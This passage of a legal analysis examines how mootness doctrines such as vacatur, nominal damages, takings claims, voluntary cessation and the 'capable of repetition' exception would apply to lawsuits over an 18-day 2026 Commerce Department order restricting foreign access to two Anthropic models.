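Withdrawing an order looks like a choice of this kind. An agency could lose in the trial court, appeal, withdraw the order and then ask the appeals court to vacate the judgment against it. The government could try this with a judgment like the one Anthropic won in August 2026. The company's best objection would be *Bancorp*, but its strength depends on how a court treats officials' motives. In *County of Butler*, the judges found that the claims had become moot for reasons outside the parties' control. They added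 that even if that were not so, they would have vacated the judgment, since nothing suggested that officials had let the orders expire to manipulate the courts. This test favors governments, because officials seldom leave evidence that they withdrew an order to avoid a ruling, and the Third Circuit starts by presuming that they act in good faith.

Preliminary rulings are a partial exception. The Third Circuit refused the nurses' request to vacate an earlier order denying them a preliminary injunction, noting that they had not asked while that order was on appeal and that the order no longer affected them. It also quoted another appeals court's statement that dismissal without vacatur is the usual practice for preliminary rulings. So if Legion had won a quick injunction in late June, the ruling would probably have survived the withdrawal, and other companies could have cited it.

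But a plaintiff may agree to give up such a ruling. In January 2026 the federal government was appealing a preliminary injunction that Washington State had won against the Commerce Department. With the state's consent, the government moved to drop the appeal and vacate the lower court's decision, and the Ninth Circuit agreed two days later, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Washington v. U.S. Department of Commerce*. A plaintiff that has what it wanted may have little reason to protect a precedent that mainly helps others.

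### One dollar in damages

A claim for money damages can avoid mootness. If a defendant owes the plaintiff for a past wrong, the debt remains after the defendant stops, so a court can still order payment.

Even a claim for a very small sum can keep a lawsuit alive after the government changes the challenged policy. Officials at Georgia Gwinnett College, a public college, stopped a student, Chike Uzuegbunam, from speaking about his Christian faith and handing out religious literature on campus. He sued, the college changed its policy, and the lower courts dismissed the case because his only remaining claim was for nominal damages, a token amount such as a dollar that marks the violation of a right. Eight justices of the U.S. Supreme Court revived the case in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), holding that nominal damages can redress a completed violation even if the plaintiff cannot, or chooses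 not to, put a price on the harm.

Chief Justice Roberts dissented alone. He warned that courts would have to give advisory opinions "whenever a plaintiff tacks on a request for a dollar" (text reprinted by Legal Insurrection). His objection has some force, because a plaintiff who sues for only a dollar really wants the ruling. Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but agreed with Roberts that a defendant should be able to accept a judgment against it (Howe, 2021, *Court revives lawsuit from student who sought nominal damages*). A defendant could then pay the dollar and end the case without any decision on whether it broke the law.

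A request for one dollar in damages, as in *Uzuegbunam*, would probably not have kept Legion's challenge to the June order alive after the withdrawal. Uzuegbunam sued state college officials under a civil rights statute that allows damages. The federal government has sovereign immunity, which means nobody can sue it without its consent, and its consent in the APA covers only "relief other than money damages". Courts have generally treated nominal damages as money damages for this purpose.

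Suing officials personally is unlikely to work either. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed damages claims against individual federal officers for some constitutional violations. Since 1980, it has refused to extend that ruling to new kinds of cases, and it is especially reluctant to do so in cases involving national security. A claim against Lutnick would be a new kind of case and would involve national security. *Bivens* also covers only constitutional violations, and Legion's main argument was that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute.

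A company can therefore use the one-dollar claim after a state withdraws a ban on a model, if the ban violated a federal right such as free speech. It would have to sue the responsible officials personally, because the civil rights statute does not allow damages claims against the state. Those officials are immune unless the right was clearly established at the time. A company cannot bring this claim against the Commerce Department.

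### What 18 days without a model might be worth

Congress has agreed to some money claims outside the APA, though none fits the June order well.

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for wrongs by its employees. It excludes claims over decisions that involve policy judgment and claims for interference with contracts. A decision to restrict a model on national-security grounds falls under the first exclusion, and Legion's lost access to Fable 5 probably falls under the second.

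The Tucker Act allows claims based on a federal contract, on a statute that requires payment, or on the Constitution. Neither Anthropic nor Legion could rely on a government contract that promised to leave Fable 5 available. That leaves the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Claims above $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims, and the claimant has six years to file.

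A takings claim does not become moot when the order is withdrawn. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Supreme Court held that when a regulation has taken all use of a property, the government must pay for the period in which it applied, even if it later repeals the regulation. A claimant would still have to show that the order was a taking.

Anthropic owns its models, and trade secrets count as property. But the June order did not seize the weights or make Anthropic disclose them. It required a licence before the company could give foreign nationals access, and courts have been unsympathetic to people who lose the chance to trade across borders. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the government had revoked a company's permits to import semi-automatic rifles. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears these claims, found no taking,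 because the company's expectation of importing the rifles had always depended on the government's permission. Anthropic could argue that its case is different because it had never needed permission. For years Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software fell outside export controls, so the company could reasonably have expected to sell access abroad.

Even then, Anthropic would have to pass the general test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which weighs a regulation's economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Expectations are the company's strongest factor and economic impact is its weakest. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month building ban as an automatic taking, and that ban lasted more than fifty times as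 long as the June order. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, some customers presumably switched to them, and both restricted models returned with most of their commercial life left. Courts also tend to give the government more latitude when it acts to prevent a danger, so the disputed evidence about the bypass would matter here too.

A customer's claim is weaker. Legion's contractual right to use Fable 5 could count as property, but the Supreme Court rejected a very similar claim in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel below the market price, and during the First World War the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output. The Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and so owed Omnia no compensation. Commerce did less to Anthropic than the government had done to the steelmaker, and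 Legion, like Omnia, was only a customer. Legion could have sought a refund from Anthropic instead, but commercial contracts commonly excuse a supplier that stops because the law requires it.

A takings claim is also a poor way to find out whether the order was lawful. The Takings Clause requires payment for authorised acts, so claimants usually have to accept, for the sake of argument, that the government was entitled to act. If Commerce had no power to issue the order, the government can argue that the claimant is in the wrong court. The Federal Circuit relaxed this requirement in *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), about the national ban on evictions during the pandemic. The ban had ended in 2021 after the Supreme Court concluded that it very probably exceeded the health agency's powers, but the Federal Circuit still let landlords sue for compensation. *Darby* is the most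 encouraging precedent for a company with losses from an expired emergency order, though the landlords had lost control over who occupied their buildings, which is much closer to a traditional taking than losing foreign users for 18 days. A developer that won on this basis would receive compensation but would not get a ruling that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

### Why tariffs were different

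In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency statute did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. The importers who sued had already paid them, and the Court of International Trade, a specialised federal court, can order the United States to pay refunds. The importers would therefore still have had a case if the President had withdrawn every tariff the day before the ruling.

Importers also had reason to keep suing after the ruling. *Nintendo Files To Dismiss Lawsuit Over Tariff Refunds* (Parreno, 2026) reports that Nintendo sued the government in March, after the ruling, and that the government began sending refunds only in mid-July. The claims were easy to calculate because each importer's loss was a payment the Treasury had received.

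Anthropic lost sales and Legion lost working time, but the shutdown order raised no revenue that a court could tell the government to return. Officials can therefore be fairly sure that a shutdown won't require the government to repay anything, whereas they know a tariff might, even if the two cost businesses equally large amounts.

The contrast with the tariff cases is weaker for customers. In April, buyers sued Nintendo in Washington State for a share of its tariff refund, believing that the tariffs had raised the price of the Switch 2 console. Parreno reported that the suit stalled while Nintendo waited for its money, and that the company then asked the court to dismiss the suit. Like Legion, the buyers bore a cost that the government had imposed on their supplier, and they had no claim of their own against the Treasury.

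### Why courts keep the rule

In *County of Butler*, Judge Jordan sympathised with people frustrated at not getting an answer, but he defended this limit on judicial power as "a bulwark against judicial overreach" that benefits everyone. A court that could rule on any past government action, even when the ruling would help no one, would be supervising the executive in general. Elected officials and voters have their own ways of doing that, and Pennsylvania's voters had just used one when they curbed the governor's powers.

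Courts also have practical reasons to dismiss moot cases. Parties with nothing at stake may argue badly or stop spending money on experts. A judge who rules on an expired order may settle a constitutional question for future emergencies based on the facts of a past one, and with hindsight the officials lacked. A judge ruling in June 2026 would have had to address whether a model's answers are an export, when Commerce had written no rule on the subject and might still write one.

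The rule may also encourage officials to back down. Commerce restored access after 18 days, presumably in part because doing so would end Legion's lawsuit. If the suit had been certain to continue, the department would have had one less reason to withdraw the order. The effect is probably small, because a lawsuit also continues while the order stays in force, and Commerce had other reasons to restore access, including a new classifier that addressed its stated concern.

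But the rule wastes work that courts and parties have already done. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) that abandoning a case at an advanced stage may waste more than it saves. The Pennsylvania plaintiffs had built a full evidentiary record and won, but eleven months later they had no judgment. The rule also gives the government an advantage over private plaintiffs, because the government controls when its own orders end. For this reason, Judge Peter Phipps, who dissented in the nurses' case, wanted the court to hear their claims. He did not say that the governor's orders were unconstitutional, "only that they cannot escape judicial review".

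A plaintiff whose case becomes moot usually has to pay its own lawyers too. A company's interest in recovering those fees does not keep the case alive, as the Third Circuit told the nurses. Winning a preliminary injunction first may not help either. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), Virginia drivers had obtained one against a state law that suspended their licences over unpaid court fines, and the legislature then repealed the law. The Supreme Court held that the drivers had not "prevailed" under the civil rights fee statute, because no court had given them lasting relief. The statute that lets smaller companies recover fees from the federal government uses the same term. Legion could therefore have won an injunction in June, seen Commerce withdraw the order a few days later, and still had to pay its own lawyers.

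## Voluntary cessation: orders withdrawn while a lawsuit is pending

Commerce withdrew the June order a week after Legion sued. If withdrawing an order always ended the lawsuit, a defendant could stop the challenged conduct, wait for the judge to dismiss the case and start again. To prevent this, the voluntary cessation doctrine lets a case continue after the defendant chooses to stop, unless the defendant proves that nobody can reasonably expect the conduct to recur.

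The plaintiff normally has to show that a court has power to hear a case, but when a defendant stops the challenged conduct during the lawsuit, the defendant has to show that the court has lost that power. The Supreme Court calls this burden "formidable". Nike met it in *Already v. Nike* (2013). Nike had accused a small shoe company, Already, of copying its Air Force 1, and Already had asked the court to cancel Nike's trademark. Nike then promised never to sue over any shoe Already had made or any similar shoe it made later. The Court held the case moot because the promise was unconditional and irrevocable, and Already could not name a shoe it planned to sell that the promise didn't cover.

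In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the government failed to show that the case was moot. The Environmental Protection Agency said it would not enforce an old plan to limit power plants' emissions and would write a new rule instead. The Supreme Court decided the case anyway, because the agency still defended the legal theory behind the plan and had not ruled out relying on it again.

### A man removed from the No Fly List

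Yonas Fikre, an American citizen from Portland, Oregon, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. According to his complaint, two FBI agents at the US embassy told him that he was on the No Fly List, which bars people from flying to, from, within or over the United States, and could not go home. The agents questioned him about his mosque in Portland and offered to help him get off the list if he would inform on its members. He refused. He alleged that authorities in the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned and tortured him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He reached Sweden and sued from there in 2013. The government had not contested these allegations, so the courts assumed they were true.

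In May 2016 the government took Fikre off the list without explanation and asked the trial judge to dismiss the case. The judge did, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. The government then filed a sworn declaration from an official at the Terrorist Screening Center, which manages the list. He said that the government would not put Fikre back on it "based on the currently available information". The judge dismissed the case again, and the Ninth Circuit reversed again. The Fourth and Sixth Circuits had accepted similar assurances, and the Supreme Court took the case to settle the disagreement.

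Before the ruling, a commentator in the Daily Journal's *Come fly with us if it's not moot* expected a compromise in which the government could end the case without further explanation if it guaranteed not to relist Fikre for behaviour it already knew about. The declaration already offered something close to that, and all nine justices found the declaration insufficient.

Gorsuch (2024), in *FBI v. Fikre*, explained that the government's declaration promised only not to put Fikre back on the No Fly List based on old facts. Fikre claimed that the government had listed him partly because of his religious beliefs, and that FBI agents had threatened to keep him on the list unless he became an informant. The declaration did not address what reasons officials might use to relist him on new facts, so it would not stop them from relisting him for attending the same mosque next year or turning the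 FBI down again.

The government pointed out that Fikre had been off the list for years and had presumably been free to practise his religion in that time. Gorsuch answered that a case does not become moot because the defendant stops the challenged conduct and then keeps litigating for a certain period. He added that the government's guesses about Fikre's behaviour could not replace an assurance about its own. Fikre might have stayed away from his mosque because he feared being listed again.

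Under the ruling, a case can become moot even if the defendant insists that it acted properly, because the test concerns only what it will do next. The judgment was provisional, and the government could try again with better evidence. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, added that the government need not disclose classified information to show that a case is moot. The government could therefore still end a No Fly List case, but only with a more specific promise. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit revived a former airman's challenge to his listing in light of the decision, Law360 reported.

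### The funding freeze

On 27 January 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the President, told every agency to pause grants, loans and other financial assistance from 5 p.m. the next day. Many recipients read the memorandum as a freeze on nearly all federal funding. Shortly after noon on 28 January, several organisations that depended on that money sued in Washington. By about 1:30 p.m. their lawyers had new OMB guidance telling agencies that the pause did not apply "across-the-board", only to programmes affected by the President's recent executive orders. That afternoon the judge blocked the pause for a few days. On 29 January OMB rescinded the memorandum.

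The trial judge refused to treat the case as moot and issued a temporary restraining order, then a preliminary injunction. She relied partly on a social media post by the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, who wrote, "This is NOT a rescission of the federal funding freeze." Leavitt also said the memorandum was withdrawn to end confusion that the court's injunction had created. The judge also had evidence that some recipients still could not get their money.

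On 21 August 2026, almost 19 months after the rescission, a D.C. Circuit panel vacated the injunction without dissent in *National Council of Nonprofits v. Office of Management and Budget*. Chief Judge Srinivasan (2026) concluded that the rescission had likely made the challenge moot. He did not question the trial judge's view that the freeze was probably unlawful.

His reasoning depends on the order of events on 28 January. The panel assumed, in the plaintiffs' favour, that the memorandum had imposed a total freeze, and asked whether OMB might impose another. Before it could have known about the lawsuit, OMB had told agencies that it did not want a total freeze, so it could hardly have said this to get the case dismissed. It had already disavowed a total freeze when it rescinded the memorandum a day later, and government lawyers never defended one in court.

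The plaintiffs pointed to Leavitt's post. Srinivasan replied that a formal memorandum to agencies counts for more than a message to the press and the public, which may put a political slant on events. He also read the post as broadly accurate, since separate executive orders still paused some funding. Agencies that kept payments frozen might have been slow to catch up, or might have been following those other orders. The plaintiffs could bring a separate case against an agency that kept its own freeze in place.

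The First Circuit had reached the opposite result on the same memorandum earlier in the year. In *New York v. Trump*, it upheld an injunction partly because the plaintiffs had also challenged the agencies' own freezes, some of which began before the memorandum. The trial judge had found that the memorandum's effects continued after OMB withdrew it. So plaintiffs who challenge both an order and the policy behind it have a better chance of avoiding mootness than those who challenge only the order.

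In its August decision in *National Council of Nonprofits v. Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the D.C. Circuit panel called the case "likely" moot but did not dismiss it, so the ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2026 that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must also show that the court probably has jurisdiction. Fikre was only resisting a motion to dismiss, so the court had to accept his allegations. The same facts could therefore keep a lawsuit alive without being enough for a preliminary injunction. In a one-page order, the panel also delayed the ruling's formal effect until seven days after it deals with any timely request for rehearing.

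The panel was more generous to the government than the justices had been in *Fikre*. At the hearing in February 2026, the government's lawyer disclaimed any interest in a vast spending halt but passed up chances to rule one out unequivocally, according to Law360's *National Council of Nonprofits v. Office of Management and Budget*. The panel inferred from OMB's early guidance that the government would not impose one. That inference is reasonable, because people seldom repeat a measure they disowned within a day, but it does not apply to an agency that stands by its order until the day it withdraws it.

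### Whether officials deserve a presumption of good faith

When the President, a cabinet secretary or a governor withdraws an order, a judge has to decide how much to trust the withdrawal. Courts have long presumed that officials do their duty unless there is clear evidence otherwise, which is called the presumption of regularity. Some appeals courts have applied it when deciding whether a case is moot. In *Sossamon v. Lone Star State of Texas* (2009), the Fifth Circuit reasoned that officials deserve a presumption of good faith because they are public servants, not self-interested private parties. It therefore assumed that a formal change of policy was genuine unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The Third Circuit took a similar view in the Pennsylvania pandemic case.

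There are sensible reasons for the presumption. Governments often change policy for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, and voters can punish officials who reverse themselves. If judges treated each change as a tactic to avoid a ruling, they would be second-guessing the motives of another branch, and officials would have less reason to correct mistakes. Courts are especially cautious when an official invokes national security. In *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman* (1948), the Supreme Court wrote that the judiciary has "neither aptitude, facilities nor responsibility" for some foreign policy decisions.

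In its reply brief in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government asked for a practical test of whether removing Fikre from the No Fly List had made his lawsuit moot. Fikre's lawyers wanted the government to identify barriers that would stop officials from putting him back on the list. The government answered that such a requirement would be rigid and often inappropriate. An agency can rarely show such a barrier, because the law usually leaves it free to reverse its decisions.

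Most of the scholarly criticism concerns the advantages that governments already have in court. Joseph Davis and Nicholas Reaves, lawyers at the Becket Fund, a religious liberty group, argued in the Yale Law Journal's online forum in 2019 that lower courts had wrongly given governments an easier test than private defendants. Becket also filed a brief in Fikre's case that supported neither side but asked for the same standard for governments and private citizens (*Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre*). The Cato Institute's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a brief from a libertarian research group, focused on selective mooting. The government fights many similar cases, so it can withdraw from those it expects to lose and continue those it expects to win. Over time the published rulings favour it, even if its conduct does not improve. A private company sued once has much less to gain from this.

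Immunity strengthens the critics' case. A company that stops polluting may still owe damages, but a federal agency usually owes nothing once its order ends, as Legion's situation showed. The agency can therefore avoid a ruling with fewer consequences.

The No Fly List is the best evidence that officials do this deliberately. The ACLU's brief *Federal Bureau of Investigation et al v Yonas Fikre* (2023) describes the government repeatedly sending plaintiffs terse notices of removal and then asking judges to dismiss their suits. In about twenty years, plaintiffs brought more than forty lawsuits over federal watchlists, and only one reached trial. The government could reply that it removed people because it had reviewed their cases, as the plaintiffs wanted, but a review prompted by a lawsuit leaves the rules for listing people untested in court.

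Gorsuch settled part of this argument by writing that the same burden applies to governmental and private defendants. He did not say how much weight a judge should give an official's promise, so a judge may still trust it more than a company's. The Sixth Circuit had already taken a middle course in *Speech First v. Schlissel* (2019), giving more credit to changes that officials make through formal, legislative-style procedures than to changes that one official can make and reverse at will.

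The D.C. Circuit's position is harder to reconcile with *Fikre*. Its precedents hold that the voluntary cessation doctrine does not apply when there is no sign that the defendant was manipulating the court's jurisdiction. If the plaintiff cannot find such a sign, the government never has to prove anything about its future conduct. Yet in *Fikre* Gorsuch relied only on what the defendant might do in the future, and an agency with innocent motives may still intend to do the same thing again. Srinivasan said that the funding case might fall within the exception but did not rely on it, so the conflict is unresolved.

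Two judges recently disagreed about how far to trust the government's statement that it had dropped the "Anti-Weaponization Fund", a fund of about $1.8 billion proposed by the Trump administration. In June 2026 government lawyers told a federal judge that a lawsuit over the fund was moot because the fund was "now not going forward", according to Roll Call's *Lawsuit to stop 'anti-weaponization' fund moot, DOJ tells court* (2026). A judge in Washington declined to block the fund, saying that he "must take the government at its word", according to Law360's *DC Judge Will Take Gov't 'At Its Word' Trump's Fund Is Dead*. At a hearing in September, a Virginia judge seemed unlikely to dismiss another challenge and worried that officials could revive the fund in a different form, according to Law360's *Judge Questions Whether 'Lawfare' Fund Fight Is Really Moot*.

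### Would the test have saved a suit over the June order?

If Legion had kept its case going in July 2026, Commerce would have had to show that it would not repeat the conduct, and the outcome would have depended heavily on how the judge defined that conduct. Commerce had a fair chance of showing this if the conduct was only the 12 June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it had re-evaluated and approved both models. Repetition was much more likely if the judge defined the conduct as using a private letter to stop all foreign nationals from using an American model over the internet.

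The funding-freeze opinion supports the broader definition. Srinivasan asked whether the government would reissue the memorandum "or one with the same allegedly unlawful features". Legion's main complaint was that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, and a new letter about a later Claude model could be open to the same complaint.

The argument for dismissal is that events unrelated to Legion's lawsuit explain the withdrawal. Anthropic and officials had been negotiating since 12 June, eleven days before Legion sued. By 30 June Anthropic had a new classifier and had made security commitments, and Commerce had evaluated the models again. A judge looking for signs of manipulation would have found little except the one-week gap between the complaint and the withdrawal, and might have dismissed the case under the D.C. Circuit's precedents.

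The commitments also made another order less likely, because officials would see future models before release and could raise concerns while Anthropic still had time to respond. Lutnick reserved the right to act again, but every agency that withdraws an order keeps that right unless a statute removes it. If reserving the right explicitly were enough to keep a lawsuit alive, an agency that did so would be worse off in court than one that said nothing. The letter also tied new controls to changed circumstances or a breach of the commitments, neither of which had happened.

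The case for letting the lawsuit continue is that Lutnick's letter is close to the opposite of what Nike promised. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by two of the firm's lawyers, one of whom represented Legion, quotes the letter's final paragraph, in which Commerce kept the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement, should circumstances change". The letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Lutnick withdrew the controls because of the diversion risks the models "now" presented. This resembles the sworn statement in Fikre's case that officials would not relist him based on "currently available information", except that Lutnick made no promise to Legion.

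Legion could also have answered the argument about Anthropic's commitments. Predicting that Anthropic would keep them meant guessing at a third party's behaviour, and in *Fikre* the Supreme Court did not accept such guesses in place of an assurance from the government itself. Legion had no say in the commitments and did not know their exact terms.

OMB had denied within a day that it wanted a total freeze, but Commerce never conceded that it had lacked the power to impose the June controls, even when Lutnick withdrew them. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions after Anthropic*, he announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which implies that the release had needed the government's approval.

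Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said it needed no interagency review and told lawmakers that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary path in the President's June executive order. A judge might discount a remark to Congress, as Srinivasan discounted Leavitt's post. But that post was in tension with the formal rescission, while Kessler's remark is consistent with what Lutnick wrote. ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) similarly warns that the episode may portend a more aggressive BIS.

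Kessler also said he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models. Commerce could argue that a proper system of rules would make emergency letters unnecessary. But Kessler had presented the letters as the way to enforce the voluntary path, so the new system might make them more effective without making them rarer.

On these facts, a judge who followed *Fikre* closely should have refused to dismiss Legion's case. Commerce had the burden of showing that the case was moot, and it had kept the power, defended it and promised nothing. The main risk for Legion was that the judge would start with the D.C. Circuit's exception and ask about motives, since the negotiations gave Commerce an innocent explanation for withdrawing the order. Legion would have found it harder to get a preliminary injunction than to avoid dismissal, because it had its access back and would have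 had to show that a second shutdown was likely to harm it before the case ended.

Anthropic would have been in a different position because it was the company most exposed to a new letter, and the threat behind its commitments gave it a continuing stake. But it had bargained for the withdrawal, so a judge could have treated the outcome as a settlement rather than a unilateral decision by Commerce.

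Commerce could probably have ended either suit with a better document, such as a sworn statement that it would not require a licence for remote use of an AI model without first issuing a public rule. That would have given Legion most of what it wanted without a ruling. If Commerce had refused to sign such a statement, a judge would have had good reason to think it meant to use the power again.

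## Orders too short to be reviewed: the "capable of repetition" exception

If Commerce had written the June order to last 18 days and let it run out, Legion could not have relied on voluntary cessation and would have needed the exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". This exception can also apply to orders that officials withdraw early, so a plaintiff can argue both, but under this one the plaintiff, not the defendant, bears the burden of proof. The plaintiff must show that the challenged action was too short for the courts to review fully before it ended, and that the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face the same action again.

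### How the test developed

The phrase "capable of repetition" comes from *Southern Pacific Terminal Co. v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1911). The Commission, which regulated railways, had ordered a wharf company in Galveston, Texas, to stop giving one exporter better terms than his competitors. The two-year order expired before the Supreme Court ruled, but the justices decided the case anyway. They reasoned that the Commission's orders usually involved continuing questions, and that courts should not be prevented from reviewing those questions because the orders were short. They did not require the company to prove that it would itself face another order.

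The Court added that requirement in *Weinstein v. Bradford* (1975). Bradford, a prisoner in North Carolina, argued that the parole board owed him certain procedures when it considered his release, but the state released him before the Court could rule. The Court held the case moot because Bradford would not face the board again, even though the board would go on treating other prisoners the same way. In *Honig v. Doe* (1988), two disabled students had challenged their exclusion from school in San Francisco. The claim of one was moot because he was by then 24 and too old for the programme that protected them, but the Court heard the claim of the other, who was 20 and still eligible.

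Courts have not settled how likely repetition must be. In *Murphy v. Hunt* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a theoretical possibility is not enough, but the majority in *Honig* accepted that repetition can be reasonably expected even if it is less likely than not.

In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the plaintiff met both requirements. Kingdomware, a small firm owned by a disabled veteran, argued that the Department of Veterans Affairs should have reserved certain contracts for firms like it. Other companies finished the work in less than two years, which the Court considered too short for full review. Kingdomware could expect the same refusal again because it had won many government contracts and would keep bidding, and the department still rejected its reading of the law.

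The Supreme Court has also found shorter periods insufficient for full judicial review. Judge Edith Jones lists some of them in a dissent published with the Fifth Circuit's *Voice of the Experienced v. LeBlanc* (2026). They include a father's 12 months in jail for not paying child support, in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), and the 18 months available to companies that wanted to spend money on a Massachusetts referendum, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978).

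### Plaintiffs who never asked for an injunction

A plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction can sometimes keep a dispute from becoming moot. Some courts therefore concluded that a plaintiff who did not seek one could not argue that the dispute had evaded review. The Supreme Court addressed that view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone carriers to pay for a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and the carriers pass the cost on to customers. The FCC resets the rate every quarter. A group of consumers and a carrier challenged the rate for the first quarter of 2022. That rate had long expired by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. The challengers could not get their money back either. As the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment explained, the consumers had paid their carriers, not the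 government, and sovereign immunity barred the carrier from claiming a refund.

The challengers had not asked the appeals court to suspend the rate, and in November 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the parties to argue whether that failure made the case moot. The National Law Review interpreted the order partly as a sign that the justices doubted whether the dispute evaded review, since the challengers could have sought a stay for that quarter.

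In a footnote to their June 2025 decision, the justices held that three months was too short to complete judicial review, and that the challengers could use the exception even though they had not sought preliminary relief. According to Reason's *SCOTUS Holds, In A Footnote*, the second holding conflicts with a limit that the D.C. Circuit and other appeals courts had imposed. In *Newdow v. Roberts* (2010), Michael Newdow had sought an injunction to stop Chief Justice Roberts from adding "So help me God" to the presidential oath at Barack Obama's inauguration. The trial judge refused, and the D.C. Circuit later held that the plaintiffs could not use the exception because they had not appealed that refusal.

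*Newdow* matters here because Legion sued in Washington. A judge could still try to distinguish it from the FCC rate case, since Newdow asked for an injunction and then gave up, while the challengers to the FCC rate never asked for one. But it would be odd to treat a plaintiff who tried once worse than one who never tried. A customer in Legion's position would still be safer requesting an injunction in the first days and appealing any refusal, even if the order is likely to end before the appeals court responds.

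### The Louisiana prison injunctions

The meaning of "too short" became a serious dispute in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. The short-lived orders in that litigation came from a judge, and a state government wanted a higher court to review them.

The prisoners who sued work on the "Farm Line" at Louisiana State Penitentiary, known as Angola. They pick vegetables by hand for hours, and the Fifth Circuit wrote that the summer heat can make conditions life-threatening. The trial judge ordered the prison to protect them, but under the Prison Litigation Reform Act, a preliminary injunction over prison conditions expires after 90 days unless the judge makes specific findings about why it is necessary and makes the order final.

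*Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, by the state's lawyers Murrill, Aguiñaga and Huettemann (2026), describes three injunctions and three failed appeals. The judge issued the first injunction in July 2024. It expired that autumn, and the appeals court dismissed the appeal as moot in August 2025. Louisiana did not ask for an exception to mootness then because it saw no sign that the judge would issue a series of such orders.

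The second injunction, dated 23 May 2025, required the prison to check the heat index every 30 minutes and issue an alert at 88°F (31°C). In June the prisoners asked the judge to extend it, and the judge replied that no extension was necessary yet, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Voice of the Experienced (VOTE) v. LeBlanc*. The appeals court agreed to expedite the appeal and heard argument on 4 August. The injunction expired on 21 August, and the court dismissed the appeal a week later.

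On 22 August, the day after the second injunction expired, the judge issued a third with the same heat-alert requirement. The appeals court hurried again and heard argument on 5 November. The injunction expired on 20 November, and the court dismissed that appeal the next day.

All three panels followed *Smith v. Edwards*, an earlier Louisiana case about moving juvenile offenders to a building at Angola. Wilson (2023) held for the court that 90 days was not necessarily too short for review, because the state could have warned the judges about the deadline and asked them to move faster. In February 2026 the full Fifth Circuit voted 11 to 6 not to reconsider the matter.

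The judges disagreed about how short an order must be to qualify for the exception. Judge Jones, joined by four colleagues, noted that other appeals courts ask whether a dispute could get all the way through the Supreme Court before it ends, which nobody thinks possible in 90 days. She argued that the three dismissals proved the injunctions were too short, and that the identical orders proved the injunctions would recur. Judge Wilson was "deeply skeptical" of the trial judge's practice of renewing expired orders, but he thought an appeals court could give meaningful review within 90 days if it moved quickly. He also considered this a poor case for changing the rule, because the state had not squarely raised the exception in the second appeal, and the trial had just taken place, so a final judgment would soon replace any preliminary order.

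Judge Jones has the better argument. Eight months before the vote, the Supreme Court had called three months too short for review. The Fifth Circuit's own record also counts against Judge Wilson's view, since the court needed 97 and 91 days for the two appeals it expedited. Louisiana did get some relief, because the appeals court had suspended part of the first injunction and all of the third while it considered them. But a stay, like a restraining order, leaves the main legal question open.

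Louisiana won the trial itself in May 2026 and asked the Supreme Court the next month to overturn the Fifth Circuit's rule. The prisoners' side filed a *Waiver* (2026), declining to respond unless the Court asked. Louisiana claims in its petition that nearly every other appeals court supports its position. That is fair on whether orders are short enough for the exception, but it shows little about whether they are likely to recur. For instance, the state cites a Fourth Circuit ruling that pandemic orders lasting about 30 days were short enough, but that court still held the case moot because it did not expect the restrictions to return.

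### Eighteen days, and the life of a model

The June order lasted 18 days, a fifth as long as the Louisiana injunctions. Even on Judge Wilson's view, no appeals court could realistically have received a trial judge's ruling, heard argument and decided the case in that time. The D.C. Circuit, which would have heard Legion's appeal, applies a much more lenient test. It has held that orders lasting less than two years ordinarily evade review, and that the test is whether a dispute could last long enough to reach the Supreme Court.

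Courts often ask whether the kind of action is normally short, not just whether this one was, so Commerce could object that its licence requirements usually last for years. The June letter had no end date, and earlier "is informed" letters often led to broader public restrictions. Commerce could say that the June requirement ended early because Anthropic fixed the problem, and that a future order might well last long enough for a court to rule on it.

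The best answer is that customers would move on to newer models before the courts finished. Anthropic released Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, according to the research group Epoch AI. That was five months after Fable 5 came out, and the median appeal in Washington takes almost 11 months by itself. If a licence requirement had stayed in force for two years, most customers would have stopped wanting the model long before a final ruling. A shutdown can therefore be too short to review even if officials never withdraw it, because new models make it irrelevant.

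Short model lifetimes also increase the harm from an interruption. Eighteen days is more than a tenth of the five months Fable 5 had before its successor arrived. An 18-day interruption in the supply of a machine that lasts ten years would harm its buyers much less.

### Who can expect another order?

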